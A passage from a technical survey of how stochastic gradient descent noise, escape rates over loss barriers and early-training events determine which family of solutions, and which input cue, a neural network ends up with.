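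They then tested whether this rise pushes a run back. They started networks at various points on a path, trained them with SGD, and moved them back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. Moving them back after every step would have removed the effect, which takes several steps of sideways jitter to develop. The networks returned to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from the ends took longer. Near the end of the path, they moved to slightly higher loss, so the push from the noise was stronger than the slope of the loss.

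Smaller batches and larger learning rates made the networks return faster, even with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. This fits the valley model if T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, as Di Carlo and colleagues assume. However, the return time appeared to grow exponentially with the batch size, whereas the valley model with a level floor predicts only proportional growth. The uphill stretch near the end might explain this, because climbing against the loss takes much longer with little noise. Adam and SGD with momentum responded more strongly to the changes in curvature than plain SGD did.

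Entropic barriers also persist later into training than loss barriers do. Di Carlo and colleagues trained groups of smaller ResNets that shared their first k passes through the data and then saw it in different orders. They measured loss and curvature along the straight lines between the final networks. The loss barrier shrank quickly as k increased, but the rise in curvature persisted for larger k. The ratio of highest to lowest value along the line was greater for the loss when k was small and greater for the largest Hessian eigenvalue when k was large. They found the same pattern in a deeper network trained on CIFAR-100. Two runs that separate late may therefore have almost no loss barrier between them and still tend to stay apart.

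The choice of path may account for some of the rise in sharpness. The ends of each path came from long, noisy training, which tends to find flat regions, while AutoNEB selected the points in between only for low loss. A search that also penalised sharpness might find a flatter path. As with loss barriers, the rise along any one path is only an upper limit on the rise a training run would have to overcome. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods favour certain paths, but they saw similar rises on the curved paths and the straight lines.

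The experiment also kept the networks on the path artificially, by repeatedly correcting them. Without these corrections, SGD left the path, so the experiment shows which way noise pushes networks along this path but not where an unconstrained run would go.

The networks at the two ends differed only in their random seeds and showed no sign of relying on different cues. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may keep well-generalising networks away from overfitted solutions, but they leave this for future work. Measuring sharpness along the curved paths between box-reliant networks and networks that ignore the boxes would be a more direct test. If sharpness falls steadily from one end to the other, drift could change the cue, as it does in the two-cue model, but if it rises in the middle, each network would tend to keep the cue it has.

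## Can gradient noise carry a run over a barrier?

If the loss rises on every path between two families, a run can switch families only by moving uphill to the ridge between them. Physicists and chemists have long studied the same problem in molecules that heat occasionally knocks from one stable state into another. Their basic result is that the average time to cross grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the noise strength. This result assumes that the noise never vanishes, but mini-batch noise vanishes where the model fits the training data exactly.

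### A noisy particle in a well

Picture a particle that slides towards the floor of a valley while random kicks of constant strength D push it about. In one dimension, its position θ follows

dθ = −L′(θ) dt + √(2D) dW,

where W is Brownian motion. Over a long time, the particle visits each position in proportion to e^(−L/D). If a ridge is ΔL higher than the floor, the particle spends only about e^(−ΔL/D) as much time there as on the floor, and it can cross only while it is there.

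Hendrik Kramers worked out the crossing rate in 1940. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, go through the derivation, which divides the flow of probability over the ridge by the probability of being in the valley. The result is

rate = (1/2π) √(hₐ|h_b|) e^(−ΔL/D),

where hₐ is the curvature at the floor and h_b the curvature at the ridge. The average wait is 1 divided by this rate. With both curvatures equal to 1 and a barrier of 1, the wait is about 138,000 units of time at D = 0.1 and about 3 billion at D = 0.05. Making the valley floor four times as sharp only halves the wait, because curvature enters through a square root while height enters through an exponential.

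In several dimensions, determinants of the Hessian replace the two curvatures. The determinant is zero at an exact fit with flat directions, so the formula needs an integral along the valley floor. To apply Kramers' result to SGD, we assume the gradient noise has variance σ² in every direction and count 1/η steps as one unit of time. Then D = ησ²/2, and the exponent is 2ΔL/(ησ²).

### The cheapest path

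Kramers' formula needs noise of the same strength everywhere. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a more general theory, in which every path has a cost and a run follows a path of cost S with a probability of about e^(−S/η). For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, the cost of a path γ(t) is

S = ∫ |γ̇ + ∇L|²/(2σ²) dt,

where γ̇ is the path's velocity. Gradient flow has γ̇ = −∇L, so following it costs nothing. Retracing it uphill means γ̇ = ∇L, which costs 2|∇L|²/σ² per unit of time. The loss meanwhile rises at a rate of |∇L|², so a climb of ΔL costs 2ΔL/σ² in total.

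No other path up has a lower action. The integrand |γ̇ + ∇L|² equals |γ̇ − ∇L|² + 4γ̇·∇L. The first term is never negative, and the second contributes 2ΔL/σ² to the action of any path that climbs by ΔL. The exponent therefore agrees with Kramers' formula.

When the noise is uneven, the most likely path over a barrier does not always use the lowest pass. Suppose one pass has a height of 1 and a noise variance of 1 along the way up, and another has a height of 1.5 and a variance of 2. Crossings are rarer when twice the height divided by the variance is larger. This value is 2 for the first pass and 1.5 for the second, so for small η nearly all crossings use the higher pass.

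### Comparing separate families

In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) extended this theory to SGD, which moves in discrete steps. They assume that the loss is smooth, that it grows without bound far from the origin, and that the points with zero gradient form a finite number of connected components. A component can be a whole family of solutions, a single minimum or a saddle. They also assume that the noise averages to zero, is rarely very large, and has some strength in every direction at every point.

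The transition cost Bᵢⱼ is the lowest cost of any path from component i to component j. A run near component i goes to component j next with a probability of about e^(−Bᵢⱼ/η). The energy Eᵢ of component i is defined using sets of arrows between components. Each set has one arrow out of every component except i, and following the arrows always leads to i. Eᵢ is the lowest total transition cost of any such set. In the long run, the share of time SGD spends near component i is roughly proportional to e^(−Eᵢ/η).

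When there are two families with one pass between them, the energy of each family equals the barrier to leaving the other. If the barrier is 1.7 for leaving the first family and 1.5 for leaving the second, then at η = 0.01 a run will, in the long run, spend about 500 million (e²⁰) times as long in the first family as in the second.

The drift theorems follow a run along one given family, so they cannot be used to compare families. The theory here compares how much time a run spends in each family, but it does not describe drift within a family. Under isotropic noise, moving a distance ℓ along a family at speed v has an action of ℓv/(2σ²), which approaches zero as v does. The theory therefore treats the whole family as a single point.

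For isotropic Gaussian noise, Azizian and colleagues find that a component's energy is 2/σ² times its loss, up to a constant shared by all components. Two families of exact solutions both have zero loss, so their energies are equal, and a run doesn't spend exponentially more time in either one, even if it is much flatter than the other. Flatness can affect only the factor in front of the exponential.

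These shares emerge only after a run has crossed the barrier many times. Each crossing can take exponentially long, so training may end long before the first one. Modern networks also break the assumption that noise acts in every direction of parameter space. Mini-batch noise is a combination of the gradients for individual examples, so 50,000 examples cannot produce noise in every direction when there are a million parameters.

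Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, later estimated how many steps SGD needs to get close to a global minimum. The average number of steps grows like e^(E/η), where E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. They prove upper and lower bounds with the same exponent up to an arbitrarily small error.

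Their example is a surface with three minima in a row. Runs start in the middle one, between the global minimum and a local minimum that is deeper than the starting one. Some runs go straight to the global minimum, but others first fall into the local one and take so long to climb out that they dominate the average time to reach the global minimum. With 500 runs at each learning rate η, this average grew exponentially with 1/η, at close to the predicted rate. The individual times formed two groups, roughly matching the two routes.

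The count stops when a run first reaches a global minimum. If shape and background solutions both fit exactly, it measures the time to reach either of them, not the time to move from one to the other. The transition costs from the 2024 paper are the right quantity for studying that move.

### Crossing between the two lines

In the earlier two-line landscape, the lowest pass between the shape line and the background line has a height of about 0.85. The lines go on forever at zero loss, which the theory doesn't allow, so suppose the loss rises when z is outside the range from −1 to 1. With isotropic gradient noise of variance 1, the expected wait for a crossing in either direction is on the order of e^(1.7/η) steps, where 1.7 is about twice the height of the pass, while drift takes about 1/η² steps.

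| Learning rate η | Exponent 1.7/η | e^(1.7/η) | 1/η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 24 million | 100 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 400 |
| 0.01 | 170 | 10⁷⁴ | 10,000 |

Kramers' formula, with an integral along the valley floor, also gives the factor in front of the exponential. For a run leaving the shape line, this factor is about 60 at η = 0.1 and 1,800 at η = 0.01, so the real waits are even longer. A run of 100,000 steps at η = 0.1 would have roughly a 1 in 15,000 chance of crossing. If the ridge were only 0.3 high and the factor stayed the same, the average wait would fall to about 23,000 steps, and the same run would probably cross several times. Larger batches lengthen the wait, because averaging 100 independent gradients divides the noise variance by 100 and so multiplies the exponent by 100.

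The long-run shares of time are much less extreme than the waiting times. Under isotropic noise, the time a run spends near each stretch of a line is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the sharpness, which is 1/(2 + z²) on the shape line and 1/(4 + z²) on the background line. Integrating from z = −1 to z = 1 gives 0.87 and 0.46, so for small η a run eventually spends about 65% of its time near the shape line. That is less than twice the time it spends near the background line, even though the shape line's lowest sharpness is only a quarter of the background line's. At η = 0.01, this preference would take far more than 10⁷⁴ steps to appear.

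This calculation uses isotropic noise because label noise from a single training example vanishes at the pass. A label error ε changes the gradient by −ε∇f, and ∇f is zero at the pass because the loss gradient, f∇f, is zero there while f is about −1.31.

The noise also weakens on the way up. Along z = 0, the cheapest climb costs

∫ 2f/(σ²f′) ds,

where f′ is the derivative of f with respect to s and σ² is the variance of the label errors. This integral diverges as the path approaches the pass. In the limit of small steps, even Gaussian label errors, which can be arbitrarily large, never carry the run across. With several examples, their gradients need not all vanish at a pass, so label noise may still work there.

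### Noise that follows the curvature

Real gradient noise is usually stronger in steep directions. Xie and colleagues model its covariance as the Hessian divided by the batch size B. Near a saddle, where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, they use the absolute value. The average wait then becomes

(2π/|h_b|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(p/hₐ + (1 − p)/|h_b|)],

where hₐ and h_b are now the curvatures along the escape direction and p is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The curvature hₐ of the valley floor now appears inside the exponential, so a run leaves a sharp minimum exponentially sooner than a flat one behind an equally high barrier.

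At z = 0, the curvature is 4 on the shape line, 16 on the background line and about −3.6 at the pass. With B = 1, p = ½ and η = 0.01, the exponent is about 45 for leaving the shape line and 29 for leaving the background line, so a run would leave the background line about 9 million times as readily. If this noise model were right, crossings would strongly favour the flatter family, but even leaving the background line would take over a trillion steps.

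Xie and colleagues tested the formula on small fully connected networks with four real datasets, repeating each escape 100 times. They varied sharpness by rescaling the parameters, which leaves the barrier heights unchanged. As predicted, the logarithm of the wait grew in proportion to the batch size, 1/η and 1/sharpness. The waits ranged from about 50 to 100,000 steps, so noise can carry small networks out of valleys within a realistic amount of training. But they recorded only when a run left a valley, not whether it later behaved differently.

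The model is less convincing for exact solutions. With squared loss, mini-batch noise vanishes at an exact fit, but the Hessian does not. Label noise matches the Hessian at an exact fit but need not match it at a pass. In the two-line landscape, the second derivative of the loss along s is f′² + f f″. Label noise depends only on the first term, which is zero at the pass, so the noise vanishes there and all the curvature comes from the second term. The true wait under label noise is therefore infinite in the small-step limit, whereas the formula gives a finite one.

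Xie and colleagues also treat movement along flat paths as negligible. But their theory leaves out the third derivatives of the loss, which cause drift.

Noise does not always drive runs toward flat minima either. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a landscape with two flat and two sharp minima in which runs move to the sharp ones even if they start in a flat one. In another of its landscapes, escape is arbitrarily slow however well you tune the learning rate.

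### Noise that fades with the loss

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, keep the link to the Hessian but let the noise fade as the fit improves. For squared loss, they approximate the noise covariance near a minimum as

Σ ≈ (2L(θ)/B) H,

where H is the Hessian at the minimum. In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the measured noise was indeed roughly proportional to the loss in the later part of training.

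Near a good fit, both the noise and the slope are small. Mori and colleagues handle this by changing the clock so that time runs slowly where the loss is low. On the new clock, the noise has constant strength and the run moves as if the landscape were log L instead of L. Climbing from 0.01 to 0.02 is then as hard as climbing from 0.1 to 0.2. The escape rate is proportional to

[L(saddle)/L(minimum)]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

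where h is the curvature along the escape direction and n is the number of steep directions at the minimum.

Suppose the exponent is −5 and the saddle has a loss of 0.85. Reducing the loss at the minimum from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changes the height of the barrier but makes the wait 100,000 times as long. At zero loss, the wait is infinite because mini-batch SGD has no noise there. Kramers' formula with constant noise would still give a finite wait.

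They checked the power law on a linear model and on a network with ten hidden neurons that sorted digits into odd and even. The network's waiting times fitted the law well with n set to 9, after an estimate of about 10 from the Hessian. In both cases, they measured how long the loss took to rise above a chosen level. The linear model has no barrier, and nobody checked whether the network had crossed one. The experiments therefore support the account of how noise pushes a run uphill but do not test what happens at a pass.

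Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type*, proves a trapping result for a fixed learning rate. The proof assumes that the noise variance is at most proportional to the loss and that, wherever the loss is low, the squared gradient is at least some constant times the loss. If the learning rate is small enough, a run that starts with low enough loss stays in the low-loss region forever, with a probability as close to 1 as you like. Such a run cannot switch families if the ridge between them is higher than this region.

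A double well shows how this can happen. The loss L = (x² − 1)²/4 has exact fits at 1 and −1, with a ridge at 0. Let the gradient noise be +√(σL) or −√(σL) with equal probability, where σ now sets the ratio of noise variance to loss. Between the two fits, the slope has size |x|(1 − x²) and the noise has size √σ(1 − x²)/2, so the slope is larger wherever 2|x| > √σ. If σ is below ¼, this includes all points from |x| = ¼ to |x| = ½, so every step in this band moves the run away from the ridge. As long as the steps are too small to jump over the band, a run near 1 never reaches −1.

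Fading noise can still help a run leave a poor solution. Wojtowytsch simulated 1,000 runs on a surface with a global minimum at zero loss and a local minimum at higher loss, starting them on the side of the local minimum. With fading noise, nearly all the runs reached the global minimum within 1,000 steps and rarely left it. With noise of constant strength, runs kept moving between the two valleys. When the learning rate also decreased over time, about a quarter of the constant-noise runs never escaped the local minimum. Fading noise therefore lets a run leave a solution with remaining error but keeps it at an exact one. If both valleys had exact solutions, the run would usually stay at the first one it settled into.

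In the second part of the work, which treats SGD in continuous time, Wojtowytsch notes that when noise vanishes at zero loss, any distribution over the exact solutions stays as it is. If 99% of runs have settled on shape and 1% on background, those proportions never change, and the same holds if they are reversed. The result of Azizian and colleagues excludes this case because it requires noise everywhere.

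There is an exception when noise acts in many directions at once. Mori and colleagues predict that a minimum becomes unstable if it has more than

2(B/(ηh) + 1)

steep directions. For the curvature of 95.6 that they measured, a batch of ten and η = 0.01, the limit is about 23. Above it, the combined noise pushes the loss up faster than the slope brings it down, even when the loss is already tiny.

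Wojtowytsch finds a similar threshold for isotropic noise proportional to the loss, and expects that just above this threshold, runs would spend most of their time near flat solutions, regardless of where they started. Nobody has proved this, and isotropic noise is an unrealistic assumption for overparametrised networks.

Weight decay and contradictory labels prevent an exact fit, so some gradient noise remains. Cross-entropy loss also prevents an exact fit, but Wojtowytsch shows that its noise variance is again at most proportional to the loss if the network's output changes at a bounded rate as the parameters move. The run can then still cross a barrier, but crossings become rarer as the fit improves.

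### Rare large jumps

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large kicks are much more common than under a Gaussian. A run can then cross a ridge in one jump instead of climbing it. The tail index, α, is 2 for Gaussian noise and lower for noise with heavier tails.

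In a one-dimensional model with noise of strength ε, crossing a barrier of height H takes a time of about e^(2H/ε²) with Gaussian noise but only about ε^(−α) with heavy-tailed noise. For H = 0.85, ε = 0.1 and α = 1, these times are about e¹⁷⁰ and 10.

The height of the ridge no longer matters, but its distance from each line does. Along z = 0 in the two-line landscape, the ridge is 1.21 from the shape line and 0.79 from the background line. Over many crossings, a run with α = 1 would spend about 60% of its time on the shape side, because a jump from there has to travel further to cross the ridge.

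Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α at between 1.0 and 1.2 for networks of reasonable size on CIFAR-10, and larger batches barely changed the estimates. But they calculated α by pooling the noise from all the parameters. Xie and colleagues object that pooled noise can look heavy-tailed even when each parameter's noise is Gaussian, as it would if half the parameters had noise of size 1 and half had noise of size 100. When they compared whole noise vectors across mini-batches instead, the noise looked close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16.

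Very large jumps are even less plausible near an exact fit. A finite dataset has finitely many possible mini-batches, so the noise at any given point has a maximum size, and with squared loss that maximum shrinks to zero at an exact fit. The positions a run visits can still have a heavy-tailed distribution. Mori and colleagues derive one from Gaussian noise that grows with the loss, since moving uphill strengthens the noise and makes moving further uphill more likely. But this mechanism requires some remaining loss. Şimşekli and colleagues also say that the theory of jumps does not yet cover minima with flat directions, which include every family of exact solutions in an overparametrised network.

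### When there is no bad valley to escape

In some models, a run does not need noise to escape poor solutions, because nothing traps it there. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which pass their inputs through a tree of multiplications. They prove that if such a network can represent the target exactly, then every parameter setting that does not fit the target has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Every local minimum that also has the smallest norm among equivalent settings is an exact solution. They checked their main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

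If a landscape has no local minima other than global ones, the exponent in the convergence time derived by Azizian and colleagues is zero. The time SGD takes to reach a global minimum then grows less than exponentially in 1/η, provided their other assumptions hold. Training can still be slow for other reasons, such as flat saddles. Furman and colleagues show that when the target is whether the number of ones among n inputs is odd or even, a half-learned solution lies at a saddle so flat that finding a way down requires derivatives of order n/2 or higher.

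A landscape without bad valleys can still have high barriers between its exact solutions. The toy network f(x) = abx is one of the simplest tree tensor networks. Apart from the exact solutions, its only point of zero gradient is the saddle at the origin, so gradient flow reaches an exact solution from almost every start. But the solutions form a hyperbola whose two branches are separate families. The absence of bad valleys guarantees that training can find a solution, but the starting point and any noise on the way down determine which family it belongs to.

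## When during training is the family chosen?

The low-loss region where a small image classifier ends up is usually determined within the first few percent of training, and for larger classifiers within the first fifth. The loss is still well above its final level then, so this happens before the stage that the drift theorems describe. But the experiments behind these figures mostly test for straight low-loss paths between finished networks, and none records which cue the networks use.

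### Branching a run

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the branching test that most later work builds on. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each to the end with its own random data order and random image alterations. After that, they measured the error rate at 30 points on the straight line between the trained copies. They called the network stable from step k if the highest error rate was less than two percentage points above the average of the two copies.

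When they branched at step 0, only a small network for handwritten digits was stable. In all the others, the error rate on the line rose to the level of random guessing, although the copies had started from identical weights. The initial weights therefore did not determine where these runs ended. Stability came later:

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
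| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are based on errors on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable somewhat later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested.

Copies that branch late also have less time to move apart, which could make them look stable. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule and trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run, no matter when they branched. The results were indistinguishable from the originals.

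This test can only show the latest step by which the family is chosen. If a straight low-loss line joins the copies, they belong to the same family, so noise after the branching step did not affect which family they reached. If there is a barrier on the line, the copies may still belong to one family, because a curved low-loss path could join them. Frankle and colleagues expect such paths to join all their networks. Noise after step 2,000 therefore probably did not change ResNet-20's family, but there is no evidence that earlier noise did.

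The test cannot show when during training a network comes to rely on one cue over another. In the linear model where every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data, the test would count a shape-only solution and a background-only solution as stable copies. Training also may not move freely between stable copies, because an entropic barrier can remain after the loss barrier has gone.

### A single nudge

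Kwok and colleagues removed the noise from this experiment by training both copies on the same data in the same order. The only difference was a small change to one copy's weights at the branching step. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights was enough to produce a large barrier at the very start of training. The same change produced a much smaller barrier 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a change of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

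The toy network f(x) = abx shows why timing can matter this much. Suppose a run starts at a = b = 0.005, just on the positive side of the ridge. A push that lowers both parameters by slightly more than 0.005 sends it to the negative branch. After 500 noiseless steps with η = 0.01, a and b are both about 0.6, and the push must be about 120 times as large because the run has moved away from the ridge, which stays fixed.

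In real networks, the barriers Kwok and colleagues measured did not grow exponentially during training, as they would if a linear approximation near the starting point described the whole process. At the start, the direction of the nudge made little difference, since random directions and mini-batch gradients both led to high barriers. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, and networks with higher barriers between them had less similar internal responses. This suggests that the nudges changed what the networks computed, though not necessarily which cue they used.

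Larger batches, a wider and shallower network, and a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually) made the runs less sensitive. Adam and weight decay made them more sensitive. Even a wide network with a long warm-up diverged after a nudge at the start.

Pretrained networks were far less sensitive to perturbations than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, BERT diverged more after 2 million pretraining steps than after 20,000 or 200,000. Perturbations early in fine-tuning again had the largest effect, which fits the earlier finding that most fine-tuned BERT models move deeper into their cluster as training continues.

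### If the noise stopped now

Yang and colleagues asked where a training run would end if its noise stopped at a given moment. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 50, and saved many checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they continued with full-batch gradient descent, which has no mini-batch noise. The end point approximates Φ(θ), the solution that gradient flow would reach from the checkpoint's parameters θ. Comparing end points shows when noise stops changing where the run ends.

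The similarity between two end points was the number of test images that both networks misclassified divided by the number that at least one misclassified. If each network makes 200 errors and they share 150, the similarity is 150/250, or 0.6. Unlike the distance between weights, this measure does not depend on the order of the neurons.

End points from early checkpoints differed substantially, while those from late checkpoints closely resembled one another. Yang and colleagues define the freezing time as the earliest time after which any two checkpoints lead to end points whose similarity is above a fixed threshold. In most settings, the run froze by the time it first classified every training image correctly.

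They also measured flatness, as 1 divided by the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Over 20 repeated runs, later checkpoints led to flatter end points with lower test loss until about the freezing time. Checkpoints after that led to similar end points. Flatness also rose during the noiseless continuations. Part of that rise has no effect on behaviour, because a network of this type can shift weight between layers without changing its function. But these shifts affect all the continuations in much the same way, so they don't explain why later checkpoints led to flatter solutions.

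They then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination, all from the same initial weights. To compare learning rates fairly, they multiplied the number of steps before freezing by η. This normalised freezing time increased with η/B, the usual measure of noise strength. Stronger noise also spread the final networks over a wider region and made them flatter on average.

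Test accuracy hardly varied between settings. The best of the 20 runs scored higher under stronger noise, but the best of 20 scores tends to rise whenever the scores are more spread out, so this doesn't show that a typical run improved.

Yang and colleagues describe the changes before freezing as hops between valleys. Their evidence for separate valleys is that runs from the same start ended in distinct clusters, with loss barriers on the interpolation paths between them. Curved paths might still connect the clusters, though. A change in Φ(θ) also does not prove a switch between families, because drift within one family changes it too.

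If the hops do cross between families, the loss need not rise. A run whose loss is still far above the minima can move from one basin of attraction to another while its loss falls. The exponentially long times needed to escape a valley after settling into it don't apply to such a run.

### Why a later freeze can favour the flatter valley

Yang and colleagues built a two-parameter model to explain their results. One coordinate, y, measures the progress of training, and the other, x, determines which of two valleys the run is in. The loss is

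L₀(y) + x(x − g₁(y))/f₁(y) for x ≥ 0,

L₀(y) + x(x + g₂(y))/f₂(y) for x < 0.

For a given y, each valley is a parabola with curvature 2/f, so a larger f means a flatter valley. The flatter valley's f is γ times that of the sharper one, where γ is a constant greater than 1. The valleys are equally deep, and the ridge between them is at x = 0. As y increases, the valleys move apart and get flatter, and the ridge gets higher.

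The noise covariance in the model is proportional to the Hessian, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues, so runs again leave the sharper valley more easily. Let ν be the overall noise level, which is proportional to the learning rate and inversely related to the batch size. A run in a valley with flatness f then waits a time of roughly

exp[f ΔL/(2ν)]

before it crosses, where ΔL is the height of the ridge. If runs hop often enough to reach a balance, the odds of finding a run in the flatter valley are about

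exp[(f₁ − f₂) ΔL/(2ν)],

leaving out a factor that depends only on γ.

At any fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens this preference. Suppose γ = 2, and the exponents for leaving the two valleys are 4 and 2. The odds are then e² to 1 in favor of the flatter valley, a share of about 88%. Doubling the noise halves both exponents and lowers that share to 73%.

But the outcome depends on the balance when hopping stops. This happens when the exponent for leaving the sharper valley reaches some value M, and the odds are then e^((γ−1)M). With twice the noise, f₂ΔL must be twice as large for the exponent to reach M, so hopping stops later. By then f₁ΔL has also doubled, so the odds are again e².

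So far, the delay only cancels the loss. Stronger noise has an advantage because of a smaller effect, the increase in M itself. With stronger noise, the balance between the valleys shifts more slowly during training, so even infrequent hops can keep up with it. Yang and colleagues estimate that the final odds grow in proportion to ν^((γ−1)/2). With γ = 2, doubling the noise therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which raises the flatter valley's share in the example from 88% to 91%. In their simulations, which started half the runs in each valley, the flatter valley's share also rose with the noise.

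The model assumes that the noise follows the curvature. Under isotropic noise, both valleys would have the same exponent, ΔL divided by a common noise strength. The preference for the flatter valley would then not grow during training, so a later freeze would not increase it. The model also assumes that the two valleys have the same depth and flatten in a fixed proportion. Solutions that use shape and background may not meet these assumptions.

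Even so, noise can select a flatter family this way without drifting along a valley floor. The direct evidence comes from a small network on MNIST, with more results from a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues did not measure cue reliance in either network, so their results don't show whether the flatter valleys contained more or less of the intended solution.

### Which cue gets ahead

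Before a run freezes, the cue the network learns fastest has an advantage, because once it fits most examples, little error remains to drive the learning of other cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a version of this for very wide networks in the lazy regime, using simplified data. Early in training, the network learns a spurious cue, which predicts the label in training but not in use, faster than the intended cue.

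The initial weights can overcome a difference in learning speed, but the slower cue may need a large head start. In the earlier model with a strong cue of value 2 and a weak cue of value 1, noiseless training keeps u₁/u₂² almost constant, and the cues contribute equally to the output when this ratio is 1. If u₂ starts at 0.01, u₁ has to start at 0.0001, a hundredth of u₂, for the contributions to be equal. When the cues have equal value, even a small initial difference lasts, so random initial weights should matter most when the network learns the cues at similar speeds.

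Noise can change the order in which a network learns its cues. Li, Wei and Ma (2019) prove this in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* for a two-layer network and data with two patterns. A straight boundary separates the classes in the first pattern, but the examples vary so much that the network needs many of them to find it. The second pattern varies little and points in one of three nearly identical directions, the middle one for one class and the outer two for the other. A few examples are enough to learn it, but the network has to arrange its neurons precisely to make them respond differently to the three directions.

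Suppose 20% of the training examples contain only the precise pattern, 20% contain only the variable pattern, and 60% contain both. With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns the precise pattern. It then has almost no error on the examples that contain both, so it learns the variable pattern from only the 20% that contain it alone. With a large initial learning rate, noise keeps changing which neurons respond to which inputs, so the network cannot keep the arrangement that the precise pattern requires. It learns the variable pattern first, from 80% of the examples, and learns the precise one after the learning rate drops.

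In the formal theorem, examples with only the variable pattern are much rarer. There are about d/2 of them, too few to find a boundary in d dimensions. If p is their share of the data and N is the total number of examples, a small learning rate leads to a test error of at least order p. A large initial rate reduces this to about p√(d/N), up to a logarithmic factor. In place of mini-batch noise, the proof uses gradient noise that is equally strong in every direction.

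Li, Wei and Ma also tried this on CIFAR-10 by adding a small patch that indicated the class. They put the patch on 64% of the images, left 20% without it and replaced 16% with the patch alone. With a small learning rate, the network learned the patch almost at once and reached 70% accuracy on images without it, compared with about 83% after training on the original dataset. With a large initial rate, it learned the patch only after they lowered the rate at epoch 30. With a small rate and random noise added inside the network until epoch 30, it also learned the patch only after that epoch, so noise can delay the learning of a cue even without large steps.

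In this mechanism, noise holds back the cue that needs a delicate arrangement of neurons, whether or not that cue is the intended one. The patches were deliberately hard to separate with a straight boundary. A plain green background might survive the noise better than the shape of a cow, and the mechanism would then favour the background.

### Training examples as players in a game

A more recent theory predicts that mini-batch noise favours the intended cue. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat each training example as a player with two strategies. The example's gradient can mainly train either a "core" part of the network, which detects the intended cue, or a "shortcut" part. A player's payoff is the reduction in its own loss. More players adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and each player also switches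 at random with a small probability.

They prove that if switches are rare enough and training lasts long enough, nearly all players end up with the shortcut strategy under full-batch training. Under mini-batch training with enough examples, they end up with the core strategy.

In a numerical example of the game, the shortcut part of the network is well trained (training intensity 0.4), the core part is not (0.02), and the interference between them is 0.5. If everyone plays core, each player receives 1.18. If everyone plays shortcut, each receives only 0.59, because the shortcut has already removed much of the loss it can remove. But a core player among shortcut players does badly, since the others push the network in the wrong direction. The core strategy does better only when more than 57% of the players use it.

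Full-batch training gives every player the same average surroundings. The population leaves the all-shortcut state only if 57% of the players switch at once, but it leaves the all-core state if 43% do. Because of this difference, the population spends almost all its time in the all-shortcut state when random switches are very rare.

A few core players can meet in a mini-batch. If they make up more than two thirds of the batch, they earn more than the shortcut players elsewhere, and the core strategy can spread from there. The number of players who have to switch then depends on the batch size rather than the dataset size.

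This may take far longer than any training run. With 60,000 examples and a batch size of 128, the core strategy needs 86 players in one batch. If exactly 86 players have switched, the chance that a random division into batches puts them all in the same batch is about 1 in 10²⁴⁴. The theorem still holds because it allows unlimited time, but at these values this mechanism cannot explain what happens in practice.

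Li, Gai and Zhang mention the related difficulty that a network may be unable to move away from the shortcut if it has learned a lot about it early on. In their second model, the two parts of the network change continuously, and more optimisation noise reduces the final bias towards the shortcut under certain conditions.

The theory also assumes that separate groups of neurons handle the two cues. The test of this assumption used a network trained on coloured digits, where the digit was the intended cue and colour the shortcut. With all other layers frozen, the last layer was retrained once to recognise digits and once to recognise colours, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit task used three and the colour task used a different one. This supports the assumption for the last hidden layer, although the penalty encourages such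 separation. The earlier layers could still share most of their neurons between the cues.

Their main experiment compared training on full batches with training on batches of 128, using the same kind of data, where colour matched the label in 90% of cases. Both networks classified every training image correctly. The examples' gradients grouped mainly by colour after full-batch training and by digit after mini-batch training. This agrees with the prediction, but noise may not be the reason. One pass through the data contains hundreds of updates with batches of 128 and only one with a full batch, so the networks may have received different amounts of training.

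### When some examples contradict the shortcut

In these coloured digits, a network that uses only colour gets 10% of the training images wrong, so training pushes it towards using the digit's shape. This pressure is absent when both cues fit the training data perfectly, as when cows always stand on grass.

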